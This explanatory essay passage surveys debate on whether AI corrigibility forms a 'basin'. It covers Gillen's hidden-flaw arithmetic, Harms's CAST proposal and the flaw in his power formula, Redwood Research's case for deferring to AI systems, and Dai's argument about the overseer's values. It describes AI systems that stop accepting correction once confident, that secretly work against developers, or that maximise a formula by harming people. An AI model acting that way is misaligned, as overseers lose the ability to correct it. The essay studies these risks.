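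Another reader thought that an AI would need less help as it became more capable, because an AI that knows it is working for someone whose interests it doesn't fully know should study those interests and correct itself. Gillen objected that such an AI stops accepting correction once it thinks it has learned enough, a problem known as fully updated deference. The reader replied that a good reasoner would look for a new explanation after a sufficiently surprising objection, such as one it had considered a billion-to-one chance. That wouldn't help with a flaw that produces no surprising objections until conditions change, though it would help with a misunderstanding that does produce them.

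### What each repair is worth

The most practical defence of repeated testing is that it helps even if it misses some problems. Researchers can improve the tools for looking inside AI systems and the theories of how training affects behaviour, and every problem they fix makes a good outcome more likely. Gillen agrees, but argues that the benefit soon levels off, and that developers have to decide whether to go ahead by estimating the risk that remains at that point.

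Suppose a system has 20 flaws that tests can reveal and 10 that they can't, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. Before any repairs, the chance of avoiding disaster is about 21% (0.95³⁰). Fixing all 20 visible flaws raises it to about 60% (0.95¹⁰), and more testing of the same kind can't raise it further. If there were 60 hidden flaws instead of 10, the same repairs would raise the chance only from 1.7% to 4.6%.

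The outcome depends on the number of hidden flaws, which nobody can count directly. Gillen estimated it by imagining a design in detail and listing the changes that would pass every test but cause trouble later. After doing this for several ideas of how an AI might work, he concluded that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail".

The method supports far less confidence than that. Gillen acknowledges that people looking for flaws may think of many implausible ones, but adds that they may also miss flaws because they keep picturing the design working as intended. AI developers have no record against which to check such estimates, comparable to the centuries of wrecks available to shipbuilders, so the exercise is better evidence that hidden flaws are a serious problem than that they make success nearly impossible.

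Gillen persuaded Max Harms, one of the idea's main supporters. Harms had proposed building an AI whose only goal is to empower its principal without manipulating them, an approach he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). He had expected an almost-corrigible AI to help people make it more corrigible. After conversations with Gillen and others, he wrote that the image of a basin had hidden a critical difficulty and made the plan look easier than it was.

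Part of the difficulty is that a system may behave almost perfectly and still need a completely different design to become perfect, and a change that large could carry it out of the basin. Harms also came to expect that, without better theory, useful feedback would vanish long before a system was reliably corrigible. He compared the problem to an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic can swap parts until the noise stops without having fixed the fault.

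Harms had also found a serious mistake in his own mathematics. His formula measured a person's power by subtracting a baseline, so an AI could score better by making the baseline worse. The baseline included the ordinary case in which people act on their real values, which would have given an AI maximising the formula a reason to ruin the world for them. Harms said that none of the researchers who had read the work seemed to have spotted the mistake, although few had checked the mathematics closely.

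Harms still considers corrigibility the most plausible way to build superintelligent AI without losing control of it, according to the introduction to *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion between him and Gillen. Gillen doubts that attempting CAST would make such an AI behave better on an early try. Harms thinks it would almost certainly be wiser to wait until people are better at alignment.

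### A basin that also requires good judgment

A defence from February 2026 requires more than correctability. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers what would happen if people handed AI systems nearly all the work of building safe successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. The hope is that the first such systems would improve their own alignment and wisdom, and that each generation would do the same for the next. Redwood calls the range of systems that could do this the "Basin of Good Deference".

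Besides being willing to accept correction, a system in this basin has to be competent enough to avoid catastrophic choices and good at work that people can't easily check. The designer's assistant may sincerely want its successor to understand the designer better. But if it writes 300 pages of instructions and doesn't mention checking what the designer means until late in the document, the successor may be worse than the assistant.

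Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but is unsure how it works or how easy it is to enter. Its greater worry is that the basin may be very hard to reach. It therefore proposes handing over control to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee. People could also keep the tasks these systems do badly, such as setting strategy, until later versions improve.

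Staying in the basin takes effort too. Redwood Research compares that effort with the effort spent on making the systems more capable. The ratio might be close to zero if researchers have already found methods that keep working as systems improve, or it might be ten hours of work on keeping the system trustworthy for every hour spent on capability. A developer with close rivals might not have that much time, although the AI systems could try to gain some, for example by persuading other developers to slow down.

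Redwood Research puts the chance that such systems would manage the risks at probably more than 90%, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. Much of the apparent conflict with Gillen comes from the estimate's assumptions. It takes a good start as given, and the analysis mostly assumes that developers have already dealt with systems that secretly work against them and with other problems that would make tests misleading. Gillen's argument is largely about whether developers can know that they have made a good start. Someone could accept both the 90% estimate and most of his reasoning by concluding that the basin is deep but that people can't tell whether they are in it.

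### Whether human values have a basin too

Even a system that becomes perfectly correctable only follows its overseer more closely, and the overseer may be wrong. Dai raised this problem in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) and suggested treating the overseer and the AI as a single agent. If people can be mistaken about their own values, this combined agent starts out with a distorted version of what the overseer really values, just as the AI did in Christiano's argument.

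Dai gave examples of such distortions. An overseer might give too much weight to the ideology of the day, or have no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs. Powerful people often prefer advisers who agree with them. Even a well-meaning overseer might be careless about new dangers, such as exotic experiences that AI makes possible or messages an AI has designed to persuade.

Dai argued that a corrigible AI seems to be safe only if there is a second basin, in which people who start with distorted values move towards better ones. But if that basin exists, it also weakens Christiano's case for preferring corrigibility, because an AI that tried to learn human values directly could start with a rough version and improve in the same way.

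One reader guessed that the basin is broad if people are careful, but very wide for some kinds of mistake and very narrow for others. It might be wide for particular moral opinions, since a person who is wrong about one question but reasons well has a good chance of noticing the mistake. It might be narrow for the principles of reasoning themselves, because people use those principles to look for mistakes. This resembles the difference between misreading "clear out" and misreading corrections. The reader was hopeful because broad principles of learning are harder to get wrong than specific values, and people can see which principles work in practice.

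Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough. He generously estimated that the equivalent of three people were working full-time on how these questions affect the risks of AI. Unless that changed, he expected a good outcome only if the basin happened to be thick in every direction.

Another reader doubted that the distortions would be disastrous unless they became permanent, and thought corrigibility reduced that risk because it avoids locking in an AI's best guess about human values. Dai disagreed, arguing that if overseers don't want anyone to challenge their beliefs, a corrigible AI may help them make those beliefs permanent. If an AI had instead learned their values directly, people could at least examine what it had learned about how they want their values to change, and might see that acting on it wasn't safe.

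The process may also have more than one stable outcome. A further reply described a scenario in which people and a corrigible AI influence each other over several generations. Even if the AI never deceives anyone and the people alive at the time approve of every step, they could arrive at a society that nearly everyone today would reject. For example, people might spend their lives with electrodes stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains, and nobody would ask the AI to change course.
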